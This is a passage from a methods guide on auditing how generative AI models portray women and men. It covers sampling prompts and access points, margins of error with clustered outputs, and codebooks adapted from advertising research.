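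Women were 50.7% of the primary characters, meaning the most prominent person in each advertisement, so the set as a whole had almost no representational bias compared with equal shares. But women and men were portrayed differently. Male voices alone narrated 61.8% of the advertisements and female voices alone 32%, although women had the majority in France. In nearly every country, women were more likely than men to appear in advertisements for toiletries, beauty products or cleaning products. In seven countries they were significantly younger than the men, and in seven they were significantly more likely to be at home. In South Korea, 55% of the female primary characters and 21% of the male ones appeared at home. The American figures were 22% and 17%, a difference that chance could explain. Men were more likely to have a working role in six countries. Among the few characters with a working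 role, men had higher status than women only in Japan.

The team then tested whether five international indices of gender equality or culture explained why some countries' advertisements were more stereotyped than others. None did, and Matthes and colleagues concluded that a country's culture matters less than people commonly think. This is their least secure result. They concede that 13 countries are few for such an analysis and that one channel may not represent a country. Errors in each country's figures could also hide a real relationship. The stereotypes found in most of the countries are much harder to attribute to the choice of channel or week.

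Each of their rules has a counterpart in an audit, with products taking the place of channels. The most-watched channel is the right choice for learning what most viewers see, so an auditor concerned with the public should start with the most popular consumer app. But a company that wants to buy a storyboard service should have that service audited, even if few people use it.

When researchers remove repeat airings, a campaign counts once whether it ran once or forty times. The sample then shows what advertisers made, which can differ greatly from what viewers saw. Similarly, if an auditor collects five outputs for every prompt, a request that a thousand customers send to the model counts no more than one that a single customer sends. The auditor can correct this only with figures on how often people send each request.

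The auditor should keep duplicate outputs, unlike Matthes and colleagues, who deleted the duplicates in their sample. If the model answers five separate requests with nearly the same storyboard, that repetition is part of the distribution, and deleting the copies would make the model look more varied than it is.

### Where the prompts come from

The simplest prompt frame is a short list of bare prompts, which only name a subject. Balestri used four: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". He sent each prompt 400 times to Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and 400 times to GPT Image 1.5, through developer interfaces with default settings except for a fixed resolution. Software then classified the faces in the resulting 3,200 pictures.

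By default, Gemini's pictures showed women 93.7% of the time, and GPT's showed men 70.6% of the time. Pooling them gives 61.5% women, which describes neither model. Prompt wording made little difference to Gemini, whose share of men stayed between 0.5% and 13.5%. It made a large difference to GPT, so the 70.6% depends on which phrases were included. The figure would have been 85% without "someone" and 64% with "a person" alone. The four phrases are a purposive sample because they were picked by hand, and nobody knows how often people use each of them.

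The software also classified 95.9% of Gemini's faces and 96.9% of GPT's as white, but these figures are less certain than the ones for gender. When Balestri measured skin color directly, over 70% of Gemini's faces for "a person" fell into the third or fourth of six skin types, ordered from lightest to darkest. Human coders might have classified some of those people differently. Almost all of GPT's faces were in the two lightest types.

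Bare prompts are good for finding a model's defaults because they specify so little that nearly everything in the picture must come from the model or the product around it. But few people need a photorealistic picture of "someone", and the defaults may not appear when a longer request mentions a kitchen, a brand and a target audience.

Grids fill a fixed sentence with combinations of terms from lists of occupations, traits or groups. Two studies from 2023 made this design popular for image generators. Bianchi and colleagues used prompts about occupations and traits. In Balestri's summary, they found that the pictures exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities and that explicitly asking for the opposite of the stereotype had limited effect. Luccioni and colleagues compared pictures from prompts that named genders and ethnic groups with pictures from prompts that named professions.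 Newer generators have replaced the ones in these studies, so their numbers are out of date, but many auditors still use the design. It produces the same number of pictures for every job, and the auditor can then compare them with workforce statistics.

A grid misses everything that isn't on its lists. It also gives a rare occupation as much weight as a common one, and its sentences are shorter and more uniform than the ones people write. An auditor who fills the list with jobs known for stereotypes will find more skew than with a random list of jobs, which is fine if the claim is about those jobs.

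Real usage logs are the only sampling frame that represents what people ask for, and they allow a true probability sample. The companies that run the products hold most of these logs and have good reasons, including privacy, not to share them. Collections available to outsiders may come from people who agreed to share their conversations, and their requests may differ from other users'. Logs also mix the model's effect on the output with the user's. If most customers who want a cleaning storyboard ask for "a mom", women will dominate the results even if the model has no bias toward them. For a claim about prompts that leave gender open, the auditor has to exclude requests that specify it before drawing the sample. Those requests still matter if the question is what the company's advertisements will look like.

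An auditor can also collect outputs already in circulation instead of prompting a model, for example by searching a social network for posts labeled as AI-generated. This comes closest to recording what the public sees. But the auditor learns little about any one model, because the posts often don't name the model or the prompt, and people post the results they like and discard the rest. Lacy and colleagues consider the population of online posts unknowable and unstable, so that nobody can tell what a set of posts sharing a hashtag represents.

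Searching adds its own errors. Lacy and colleagues cite a search of the *New York Times* for three African countries that returned 7,454 stories, 91% of which did not focus mainly on any of the three. They recommend measuring a search's precision, which is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and its recall, which is the share of all relevant items that the search retrieves. Multiplying the number of retrieved items by precision and dividing by recall gives an estimate of the true number of relevant items. With a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, the estimate for 55 retrieved articles is 55 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 88 relevant ones. Correcting the total this way doesn't correct a skew in the sample, since the posts that the search missed may show different people from the ones it found.

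### One prompt sent to an app and to a developer interface

Even with the same prompt, the result can depend on the access point, the route by which the auditor obtains outputs. Flathers, Smith and colleagues (2026) show this in *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* for Sora 2, the video model that OpenAI released in September 2025. They sent the single word "Depression" 50 times to the consumer app and 50 times to the developer interface (API). They left out any detail so that the system would have to supply the setting, people, mood and story. They generated all 100 videos between 21 and 28 November 2025, using a new account with no history for the app.

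Two coders watched every video and recorded whether its mood shifted and in which direction. They coded a recovery when the video moved toward something lighter or more hopeful, for instance when a person got up and went outside or the music became more uplifting. They found a recovery in 39 of the app's 50 videos (78%) and 7 of the API's 50 (14%). In a typical app video, a man under a personal storm cloud turns toward a bright window after about six seconds and ends up smiling in the sunshine, while a typical API video shows somebody in a gray hoodie sitting on a bed in a dim room for all twelve seconds.

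Gender also differed, with mostly male people in the app's videos (68%) and mostly female people in the API's (59%). An auditor who used only one of the two would have reported that Sora 2 associates depression with men if they chose the app and with women if they chose the API.

The choice of access point changed the story and the gender balance, but much else was the same. Across all the videos, 88% of the people were between 20 and 30 years old, 98% were alone and 96% looked downward at some point. Stock imagery of depression, such as hoodies, windows, beds and rain, recurred in both sets.

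Flathers and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses in the study. The coders knew which videos came from the app and may have seen what they expected. But software measurements support the coders' findings. The app's videos grew steadily brighter while the API's did not, and the app's had about three cuts each, compared with fewer than one for the API's. The app's clips lasted 10 seconds by default and the API's 12, but this is unlikely to explain the gap in recoveries, since the API's clips had more time to reach one. The gender difference is smaller and, with about 50 videos from each source, less certain. The study also used only one word, so the gap might be much smaller for other subjects.

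The researchers could not determine the cause. The app is a social network whose guidelines prohibit content that seems to promote depression, which could favor happy endings. So could its operators' interest in videos that people will watch and share. The researchers' diagram describes video platforms in general and is not OpenAI's account of Sora. In it, both routes pass through filters on prompts and outputs, but only the app has an extra layer that can process or transform the prompt before the model receives it.

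Whatever the cause, the Sora 2 app and API were two separate populations for sampling, and an auditor has to name which one the claim concerns. Someone worried about what depressed teenagers see should sample the app, while a developer building a product on the model should sample the API, preferably through the product's own code. The developer's instructions and filters will create a third population. Balestri's pictures came through developer interfaces, so they don't show what people get when they type "a person" into a consumer chatbot.

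### Accounts, settings, languages and dates

Outputs may also vary by account, because a product may adapt to an account's history, country or subscription. A new account, like the one in the Sora study, gives a clean and repeatable starting point, but it represents only first-time users. To support a claim about regular users, the auditor needs several accounts with ordinary histories, or at least a comparison between a new account and an old one.

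Developer interfaces often let the user change settings, including how random the outputs are. Reducing the randomness can make a model's outputs look more uniform than the ones its users see. Default settings are usually the best choice because most people never change them, but defaults differ between products, as Sora's clip lengths did, and companies can revise them. The auditor should therefore record the value of each setting, even when it is the default.

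Results from English prompts may not hold for other languages. An auditor who translates a prompt into a language with grammatical gender may unintentionally specify a woman or a man, because the form of a job title can indicate gender, as it did in some of the German titles Klassert and colleagues used. The storyboard company could treat languages as strata and sample those its customers write in.

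Some products expand a short prompt into a detailed one before generating anything, so an auditor who types "Depression" may be looking at the model's response to a longer prompt written by software. The results still describe the product, because users' prompts are rewritten in the same way, but they don't show that the model itself associates the word with what appears in the video. The auditor should save the rewritten prompt whenever the interface returns it. When it doesn't, sending the same prompts through the app and the API can at least reveal that something between the user and the model affects the output.

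Whether to sample over a short or long period depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. For a claim about one version of a model, a short period is better, and the auditor should note the version and the dates. Flathers and colleagues collected everything within about a week, to reduce the risk that OpenAI would change the model halfway through. For a claim about what customers received over half a year, the auditor should spread the requests over randomly chosen days in that half-year, since consecutive days represented six months badly in the newspaper test. In either case, it's safer to alternate between products than to finish one before starting the next. If the auditor collects all the app's outputs in the first week and all the API's in the second, an update in between will look like a difference between the two.

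Finally, some requests will produce no output. Suppose the storyboard model refuses 40 of the 400 requests, all 40 for drain cleaner or oven spray. The remaining 360 storyboards will contain less heavy cleaning than the auditor planned, and if men do more of that work in the storyboards, the set will show fewer men cleaning than it should. The auditor should count each refusal and draw a replacement from the same product type, similar to Gerbner's rule of taping another episode of the same series. Substituting prompts the model is more likely to accept would hide the problem. The auditor should also count repeated attempts. A request that succeeds on the fourth try has produced three refusals and one storyboard, and a customer might have given up after the first refusal.

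## How many prompts and how many outputs per prompt

The auditor in the invented storyboard example has the budget to have 400 storyboards coded. These could come from 400 prompts with one output each, 80 prompts with five each, or 8 prompts with fifty each. The coding costs the same in all three designs, but the first gives an estimate of the share of storyboards that show a woman cleaning that is about five times as precise as the last.

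### The margin of error of a share

If outputs are independent of each other, the standard error of a share p among n outputs is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of samples, the sample share is within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. That distance is the 95% margin of error. If the true share is 50% and the sample has 400 outputs, the standard error is √(0.25 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, and the margin of error is 4.9 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many outputs.

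Outputs are independent if the code for one doesn't help predict the code for another. Five storyboards from one prompt usually aren't independent. If the first four storyboards for a bathroom cleaner all show a woman scrubbing, the fifth probably will too, because outputs of one prompt share its topic and, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts it, "whatever pull it exerts on the model".

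This can seem odd, since the model has no memory of the first four storyboards when it generates the fifth. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) distinguishes between claims about this one prompt and claims about all customer requests. The five storyboards are independent draws for a claim about this prompt, so the formula holds. For a claim about all customer requests, they all depend on the one request that was drawn from the company's files, and another draw would have produced a different one.

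The intraclass correlation measures how much outputs of the same prompt resemble each other. Let B be the variance between prompts, which is how much the prompts' own shares differ, and W the average variance among outputs of the same prompt. The correlation is then

ρ = B / (B + W)

The intraclass correlation is 0 if every prompt yields a cleaning woman equally often, and 1 if every prompt yields one either always or never. It is about 0.5 if half the prompts yield one 85% of the time and the other half do so 15% of the time.

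The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance increases the sampling variance. For m outputs per prompt, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective number of outputs is the number of independent outputs that would give the same precision, and it equals the actual number divided by the design effect. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. For a correlation of 0.5 and a true share of 50%, the three designs compare as follows.

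| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Design effect | Effective number of outputs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 4.9 points |
| 80 | 5 | 3 | 133 | 8.5 points |
| 8 | 50 | 25.5 | 16 | 24.7 points |

However many outputs the auditor collects from one prompt, their effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this case.

### Correlations in real evaluations

Recent evaluations have found correlations between answers to the same prompt that are large enough to matter. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, sent 120 prompts to four models five times each, asking for an estate agent, car dealer or insurance broker, and recorded whether the answer named a person. The correlation was 0.258, which with 20 answers per prompt gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery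 in Google's Gemini models, reports a correlation of 0.171 and an effective sample of about 1,716 from 8,830 responses, which made its published margins about 2.3 times too narrow. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured how consistently a model repeated its favored answer to mathematics problems, and found correlations of 0.44 and 0.48 on two benchmarks.

The correlation depends on what the coders record. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 outputs per version. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Those percentages include differences between models. For a single model, the same figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 for originality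 and 0.3 for the number of ideas. Each variable in an audit therefore has its own design effect, and the auditor should plan for the variables that the main claim depends on. A pilot with a few dozen prompts and several outputs per prompt gives a rough estimate of the correlation.

The margin of error for Balestri's pictures of "a person", "someone" and so on depends heavily on how we treat the four phrases he used. His percentages imply a correlation of about 0.45 between GPT Image 1.5's pictures from the same phrase. If all 1,600 of its pictures were independent, the 70.6% share of men would have a margin of error of 2.2 points. If the four phrases were instead a random draw from a long list of such phrases, the margin would be about 52 points, and we would learn almost nothing about the average phrase. For Gemini, whose share of men changed much less with the wording, the margin would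 be about 10 points.

Once the data are collected, the auditor can calculate the correct margin without knowing the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the outputs of each prompt first and computing the standard error from those averages. For the storyboards, that means turning 400 codes into 80 shares and dividing their standard deviation by √80. For quantities without a simple formula, such as the subordination ratio, the auditor can repeatedly resample whole prompts, with all their outputs, and measure how much the result varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this.

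### When to repeat a prompt

For a fixed total of N outputs, the variance of the estimated share is (m × B + W) / N. It rises with m whenever prompts differ at all, so one output per prompt is best. Repeats can pay only if each additional prompt has a cost of its own. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe give the best number of outputs per prompt as

m = √((cost of a prompt / cost of an output) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

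In an audit, the cost of an output includes the cost of coding it. If an expert has to write each prompt, at nine times the cost of generating and coding one storyboard, the best number of outputs per prompt is three when the correlation between outputs from the same prompt is 0.5, and nine when it is 0.1. But the storyboard company has 6,000 requests on file, so another prompt costs almost nothing. If the auditor wanted only the overall share, 80 prompts with five outputs each would therefore be a poor design.

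Learning how the outputs of a single prompt vary requires more than one output per prompt. Suppose 400 prompts with one output each produce 200 storyboards that show a woman cleaning. Every prompt might produce such a storyboard half the time, or 200 prompts might always produce one and the other 200 never. A customer who dislikes a storyboard can ask again in the first case, but asking again won't help in the second. A second output per prompt would distinguish these cases, because about half the prompts in the first case would produce one storyboard with a woman cleaning and one without, and no prompt in the second case would.

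Measuring the share for a single prompt takes far more outputs from that prompt. At a share of 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points with 50 outputs and 10 points with 100. A sensible compromise is to collect one or two outputs from most prompts and 50 or more from a few especially important ones, such as the company's most common request. The auditor should report those few separately or weight them so that they don't dominate the overall share.

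Reducing the model's randomness is a bad substitute for repeats. In Miller's example, a model answers a yes-or-no question, and its probability of answering yes is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Turning off the randomness changes every probability above one half to 1 and every other to 0, which triples the variance between prompts. It can also shift the average. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly from one third to 1, the share of yes answers rises from 67% to 75%.

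### Too few prompts, or too many alike

The margin of 24.7 points for eight prompts is still too small. The multiplier 1.96 is correct only if the auditor knows the standard error, but the auditor has to estimate it from only eight shares, which may by chance lie closer together than the shares of all prompts do. The usual correction is to use Student's t distribution, which raises the multiplier to 2.36 and the margin to about 30 points. With 80 prompts, the correction is negligible.

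*GYROval* (2026) cites econometric work that puts the minimum for the standard clustered methods at about 50 groups. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time give one 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that the usual intervals fail in small evaluations with grouped questions, and that a Bayesian model of the groups did better.

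Counting prompts can mislead if many are near copies. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) points out that people who write adversarial prompts often write several in a row that target the same weakness. If ten of the auditor's 80 prompts are rewordings of one detergent request, the analysis should treat them as one group. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* likewise treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs as one unit.

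### Categories that hardly appear or never do

When a category never appears, the formula for the standard error gives zero, which would mean certainty. The rule of three gives a better answer. If a feature has a true rate r, the chance of missing it in n independent outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound close to 3/n. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) reports no women in 64 pictures of a "competent person" by Stable Diffusion. By the rule of three, the true share of women could still be nearly 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that an auditor needs 299 outputs without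 a single case to get the bound below 1%.

The bound applies only to the prompt that produced the outputs. Suppose none of the auditor's 400 storyboards shows a man doing laundry. If each storyboard came from a different prompt, the rule of three puts the true share across prompts below 0.75%. If the 400 came from only eight prompts, and one prompt in ten always produces such a man, the auditor has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of drawing none of those prompts. In the worst case, where all outputs of a prompt are alike, the upper bound is 31% with eight prompts and under 4% with 80.

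Rare categories also limit what the auditor can learn about portrayal. If 2% of storyboards include a character who uses a wheelchair, 400 storyboards will contain about eight, too few to tell whether these characters clean, speak or get corrected more often than others. The auditor would need about 5,000 storyboards to expect 100 of them. Asking the model for wheelchair users would produce plenty, but it may portray them differently on request than when it includes them unprompted.

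### Planning for a difference

To compare two models, the auditor should send both the same prompts. A request that pulls one model toward showing a woman will often do the same to the other, and this shared pull cancels out when the auditor subtracts one model's share from the other's, prompt by prompt. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts, which for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference becomes

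n = 7.85 × (D + W₁/m + W₂/m) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, D is the variance across prompts of the difference between the models' shares, and W₁ and W₂ are the two models' variances among outputs of the same prompt.

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a 10-point difference, with shares near 50%, a correlation of 0.5 between outputs from the same prompt, and five outputs per prompt. B and W are then both 0.125. If each model receives its own prompts, D is 0.25 and the auditor needs 236 prompts per model. If both models receive the same prompts, and their shares have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, D falls to 0.05 and 79 prompts are enough. The ordinary design effect would overstate the uncertainty of the same-prompt comparison, because it includes variation between prompts that affects both models equally and so cancels out.

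If the number of prompts is fixed, collecting repeated outputs for each one can make a comparison much more sensitive. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of a test with 164 programming questions. If the auditor ignores that both models answered the same questions, the models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different. Comparing the models question by question lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data concern only right and wrong answers, so the gain for portrayals could be smaller. When new prompts are available, adding them is still better than repeating existing ones. In simulated surveys of artificial respondents, *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) found that using the budget for rewordings detected differences better than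 using it for repeats or more respondents.

The same method works for comparing two groups within one set. The auditor computes the gap between women and men for each prompt, then the standard error from those gaps. The storyboard claim is that the gap exceeds 10 points, so δ is the distance between the expected gap and 10. If the auditor expects a gap of 15 points, δ is 5, and the audit needs four times as many prompts as it would for a δ of 10.

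### Generating many outputs and coding some

A model can write thousands of storyboards in an afternoon, but people may need weeks to code them, and some of that time goes to having two people code the same outputs to check their agreement. Two-phase sampling suits this imbalance. In the first phase, the auditor generates a large set and sorts all of it into groups using a quick, rough indicator of a rare category. In the second, people code a random sample from each group, with a larger fraction from the group where the rare category seems likely.

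Suppose (the figures are again invented) the auditor generates one storyboard for each of the 6,000 requests, and a word search flags 300 that may include a wheelchair user. Coders examine 200 of the flagged storyboards and find a wheelchair user in 150 of them. They also examine 200 of the other 5,700 and find a wheelchair user in 2 of them. The estimated total is 300 × 0.75 + 5,700 × 0.01 = 282 storyboards, or 4.7%. A simple random sample of 400 would have contained about 19 storyboards with a wheelchair user, whereas this one has 152, enough to study how wheelchair users appear.

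The word search doesn't have to be accurate, because the coders also sample the storyboards it didn't flag. A poor search only makes the estimate less precise. But the auditor must apply the weights, because the unweighted share would be 152 out of 400, or 38%. Each of the two cases found among the unflagged storyboards represents 28.5 storyboards, including itself, so a single coding mistake in that group would change the estimated total by about 10%. It's worth having a second person check those two cases.

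## Writing the codebook

The auditor in the invented storyboard example now has 400 storyboards and can test the claim that the share of women doing housework exceeds the share of men doing it by more than 10 percentage points. Coders follow the codebook to turn the storyboards into a table of codes. Its first rule sets the unit of analysis, which is what each row of the table represents. The unit can be an output, a depicted person or a scene, and the choice can decide whether the claim holds.

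### Outputs, people or scenes

Suppose that 240 of the storyboards show a woman cleaning and 200 show a man cleaning, and that no storyboard shows more than one woman or more than one man cleaning. Each storyboard has six scenes, and 300 women and 500 men appear in the whole set. On average, a woman who cleans does so in three scenes, and a man who cleans does so in one.

| Unit | Women cleaning | Men cleaning |
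|---|---|---|
| Output | 240 of 400 storyboards (60%) | 200 of 400 storyboards (50%) |
| Person | 240 of 300 women (80%) | 200 of 500 men (40%) |
| Scene | 720 of 2,400 scenes (30%) | 200 of 2,400 scenes (8%) |

The gap is exactly 10 points when the unit is the output, so the claim fails, but 40 points when the unit is the person, so the claim holds. The person is the right unit because the claim is about shares of women and men. Counting outputs mixes up how often women appear with what they do when they appear. Scenes would be the right unit if the concern were how much of the time viewers see a woman cleaning.

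An auditor who is unsure which unit to use should record the smallest one the budget allows, because rows for people can be combined into storyboards later, but not the reverse. The codebook by Döring and colleagues lets coders either describe one focal person per picture or number everyone in it and fill in each variable once per person. Coding only the focal person is faster, but it can't show whether women mostly stand in the background.

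Problems arise when a variable doesn't fit the unit being coded. In *Pixels of Prejudice*, Elhosary (2025) codes 1,200 generated news images, treating each whole picture as the unit, and allows only two values for gender, male and female. Neither value describes the pictures that show families or protests.

If the person is the unit, coders also need a rule for recognizing the same person across scenes. An actor in a commercial stays the same person, but a generated video may change a character's face or clothes between shots. The auditor could tell coders to assume the character is the same person unless the script or the action introduces somebody new, and to record the change as a flaw.

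### The categories of 1975 and their successors

More than 70 studies of gender in advertising use categories that Leslie McArthur and Beth Resko published in 1975, according to *Gender stereotypes in original digital video advertising*. Matthes and colleagues coded a shorter list of similar variables. Dauria's (1979) replication, in *The Portrayal of Men and Women in American Television Commercials*, gives the most detailed account of the original categories among the sources used here. The table lists the main variables, along with age, which later studies added, and restates each for generated material.

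| Variable | Categories for television | Where it fits | Restated for generated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central figure | Adults who speak or stand out visually, at most two | Images, text, video | Largest figure in an image, most lines in a text, most time on screen in a video |
| Basis of credibility | Product user or authority | Text, video; images only if they show a demonstration | Two yes/no codes: uses the product, explains the product |
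| Role | Spouse, parent, homemaker, girlfriend or boyfriend; worker, professional, celebrity, interviewer or narrator | Text, video; a single image seldom reveals family ties | Only roles that words, a uniform or an action establish |
| Setting | Home, store, workplace, other | Images, text, video | Add "imaginary place" and "no identifiable place" |
| Age | Bands, often divided at 35 | Images, video; text if it gives an age | Apparent age in pictures, stated age in text |
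| Argument | Scientific, nonscientific, none | Text, video | Same categories for every speaker, including the narrator |
| Reward | Approval from others, self-improvement, saved time, labor or money, other | Text, video with an ending | What the person has gained by the end |
| Product | Body, home, food, other | Images, text, video | Copied from the prompt, unless the model chose the product |
| Voice-over | Man, woman, chorus, other | Video with sound; scripts with a narrator | Narrator's perceived gender, with "not stated" for scripts |

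The rule for choosing central figures needs the most care, because every later code depends on it. McArthur and Resko coded both people if a commercial had only two adults, and one of each sex if it was unclear which two figures were most central. Dauria coded only the adults on whom the commercial focused. In a potato chip commercial with many adults, he coded only the singer Roy Clark. Men were 57% of the central figures in the original study and 49% in Dauria's, and he suspected that his stricter rule explained the difference. But the year, days and viewing hours also differed, and the original study's practice of picking one person of each sex in unclear cases should have moved its count toward an even split. With samples of 299 and 210 figures, chance could also produce a gap of that size.

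The credibility variable produced one of the original study's largest differences between men and women. McArthur and Resko coded 70% of the men as authorities on the product and 86% of the women as users. In Dauria's sample, 52% of the men and 27% of the women were authorities. The variable suits the storyboards because it captures scenes in which a woman wipes while a man explains. But coders have to choose between authority and user even when one person is both, so the table splits the variable.

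Dauria found that several of the categories overlapped or were incomplete. One bread commercial introduced a woman as a baseball coach and then showed her as a mother at home with her daughter. Coders could have recorded either role, so the codebook needs either a field for the role in each scene or a rule for which role takes precedence. His coders also recorded arguments only for people on screen, although the voice-over often supplied the facts and figures. That omission matters because 101 of the 163 commercials with a voice-over used only a man's voice, and two used only a woman's.

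A large "other" category is a sign that a list doesn't fit the material. Dauria put 86 of 211 settings under "other", which included unknown places. He thought commercials might be becoming vaguer, but an auditor who finds a large "other" category in a pilot should look at what the coders put there and add categories. The study of online video added separate codes for fictional and animated settings, which covered more than a quarter of its central figures.

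Age bands make it hard to compare results with older studies. Matthes and colleagues divided adults at 35, whereas the online video study divided them at 35 and 50. If coders record the apparent decade of life, the auditor can later approximate either division.

The online video study also shows how hard it is to interpret a finding of no difference. It covered 324 videos that won advertising awards between 2010 and 2017. Men were the central figure in 212 and women in 112, but none of the ten other variables, including credibility and setting, differed significantly by gender. The paper concludes that the videos portrayed women and men equally, but also suggests that the old categories might be outdated. Both could be true, and award juries may also prefer videos without stereotypes. An auditor who uses only these categories and finds no difference will face the same uncertainty, which is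 one reason to code posture and framing as well.

### Posture and the size of the face

In the 1970s, the sociologist Erving Goffman described poses and arrangements that present women in advertisements as subordinate. In what he called the feminine touch, a woman's fingers trace or barely touch an object instead of gripping it. In the ritualization of subordination, she lies down, bends a knee or tilts her head. In licensed withdrawal, she looks away or seems mentally absent. In function ranking, a man directs the work and a woman carries it out.

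Chun (2023), in *Pygmalion and Waifu*, applied three of these displays, along with body display and depersonalization, to AI images posted in a Facebook group with over half a million users. *Amplification of conventional female gender displays and reinforcement of Asian stereotypes* (2025) also analyzes images from a public Facebook group. Chun collected more than 12,000 images in a week, took a random selection and kept the 221 that showed women. A sample without men suits his question of whether Asian women appear in such poses more often than Black women. But it can't show that the model or its users pose women differently from men, because coders would have to apply the same codes to images of both.

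Goffman's poses fit images and video. You can rarely tell from text how somebody holds a bottle, but you can often tell who gives instructions, so function ranking works for the storyboards. The feminine touch is the riskiest code for generated pictures, because a hand that barely touches an object may be badly drawn. Coders should leave touch uncoded if the hand is malformed.

Face-ism is the tendency to give men's faces more of the picture than women's. Dane Archer and colleagues introduced a measure of it in 1983, dividing the height of the face by the height of the visible part of the person. A head-and-shoulders portrait therefore scores higher than a full-length one. The measure works for any picture with a visible face but doesn't apply to text. For video, the auditor has to choose which frames to measure, for instance one every second.

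### Faces, tilts and smiles in 1,344 portraits

Weinmann and colleagues tested several of these measures on generated images. They preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. They collected 1,344 images from DALL-E 3 (through Microsoft Bing), Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion SDXL in two rounds, in early March 2025 and four weeks later, in case the first round reflected a brief fluctuation. Every prompt began with "color portrait photograph of a". To measure representational bias, they completed it with "person", "competent person" or "warm person" and collected 192 images for each. To measure presentational bias, they completed it with "man" or "woman" and collected 384 images for each.

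The researchers expected more men than women among the images of a "person", but 73% showed women. Adding "competent" lowered the share of women to 23%, as they had predicted. Adding "warm" hardly changed the share, although they had expected it to rise.

| Share of women | DALL-E | Stable Diffusion | Midjourney | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 48% | 88% | 84% | 73% |
| "Warm person" | 45% | 81% | 88% | 71% |
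| "Competent person" | 28% | 0% | 42% | 23% |

The totals don't describe any of the platforms well, but the share of women fell on all three when the prompt specified competence. The "person" result may depend on the rest of the prompt. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that the models might associate color portraits with women more than with men. "Warm" was a poor word for a friendly character, since a model can interpret it as temperature and draw someone in a woolly hat.

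For the pictures of a "man" or a "woman", software located points on each face and calculated how much of the image the face covered. Unlike Archer's measure, this score falls when there is empty space beside the person. The team therefore measured 30 images by hand in Archer's way. The two measures had a correlation of 0.87, which is close enough for comparing averages but not for using the measures interchangeably. On average, men's faces covered 13% of the image and women's 10%. DALL-E and Midjourney both showed this difference, but Stable Diffusion showed none. The word "portrait" in the prompt seems to have led it to draw nearly everyone close up, which leaves little room for a difference. An auditor who wants to measure face-ism should avoid prompts that dictate the framing.

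Women's heads tilted sideways by 7.7 degrees on average, and men's by 5.6. This difference was largest in DALL-E's images, small in Stable Diffusion's and not significant in Midjourney's. The software's measurements of tilt matched those made by hand almost perfectly.

Coders were to record whether each person smiled, so that the team could compare the shares of women and men who did. The measure failed because nearly all the faces from each generator got the same code, so it couldn't show a difference between women and men. All 258 faces from DALL-E smiled, as did 97% of those from Stable Diffusion, but only two of Midjourney's 256 did. The pooled figure would have hidden this problem, because 66% of all the faces smiled, which looks like plenty of variation.

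Weinmann and colleagues replaced the code with a measure of how strongly the lips curve. They drew a triangle between the corners of the mouth and a point midway between the lips, then averaged the two angles at the corners. Among the smiling faces from DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, the average was 16.6 degrees for women and 14.0 for men. The difference is much too large to be chance, and an earlier study had validated the measure. But the team chose the measure after seeing the images, so the result is weaker evidence than a planned test would have provided. They would have found the problem before registering their plan if they had run a pilot with 20 images from each platform.

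In the "man" and "woman" conditions, the team discarded and regenerated 59 Midjourney images in which the face was covered or missing, or the head was turned so far that only one eye showed. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring tilt, because the software needs a visible face. But a face turned away can be what Goffman called licensed withdrawal, and an auditor who discards such images can't find out whether women turn away more often than men. It would be safer to keep the images, code the direction of the face, and mark only the tilt as missing.

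### Malformed figures, near-copies and refusals

Codebooks for generated images need codes for malformed figures, which television coders never had to deal with. Döring and colleagues have coders record whether an image contains at least one visual error, and whether any text in it contains one. The *AI-Generated News Headline Image Codebook* includes codes for whether any part of the face is distorted, and whether lighting, contrast or blurring makes race, gender or age hard to identify. Such codes belong in separate columns from the portrayal. If a man with three arms is mopping a floor, the coder should record both the extra arm and the mopping. If coders drop every malformed figure, and the model draws people in the background worse than those in front, the audit will lose mostly background figures.

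A generated crowd may consist of thirty near-copies of one face. If each copy gets a row, that picture will count as much as thirty portraits. The codebook can limit individual rows to, say, the five largest figures in each output and add a single row for the rest of the crowd, with a code for whether its members look nearly identical. The limit has to be the same for all outputs.

Whole outputs can also be near-copies of each other. Elhosary requested four images for every prompt and found that the four barely differed in who appeared or how the model had composed the scene. Every image count in the paper's results is a multiple of four, which suggests that the four images always received the same codes. The auditor should keep such outputs but add a code for near-copies from the same prompt.

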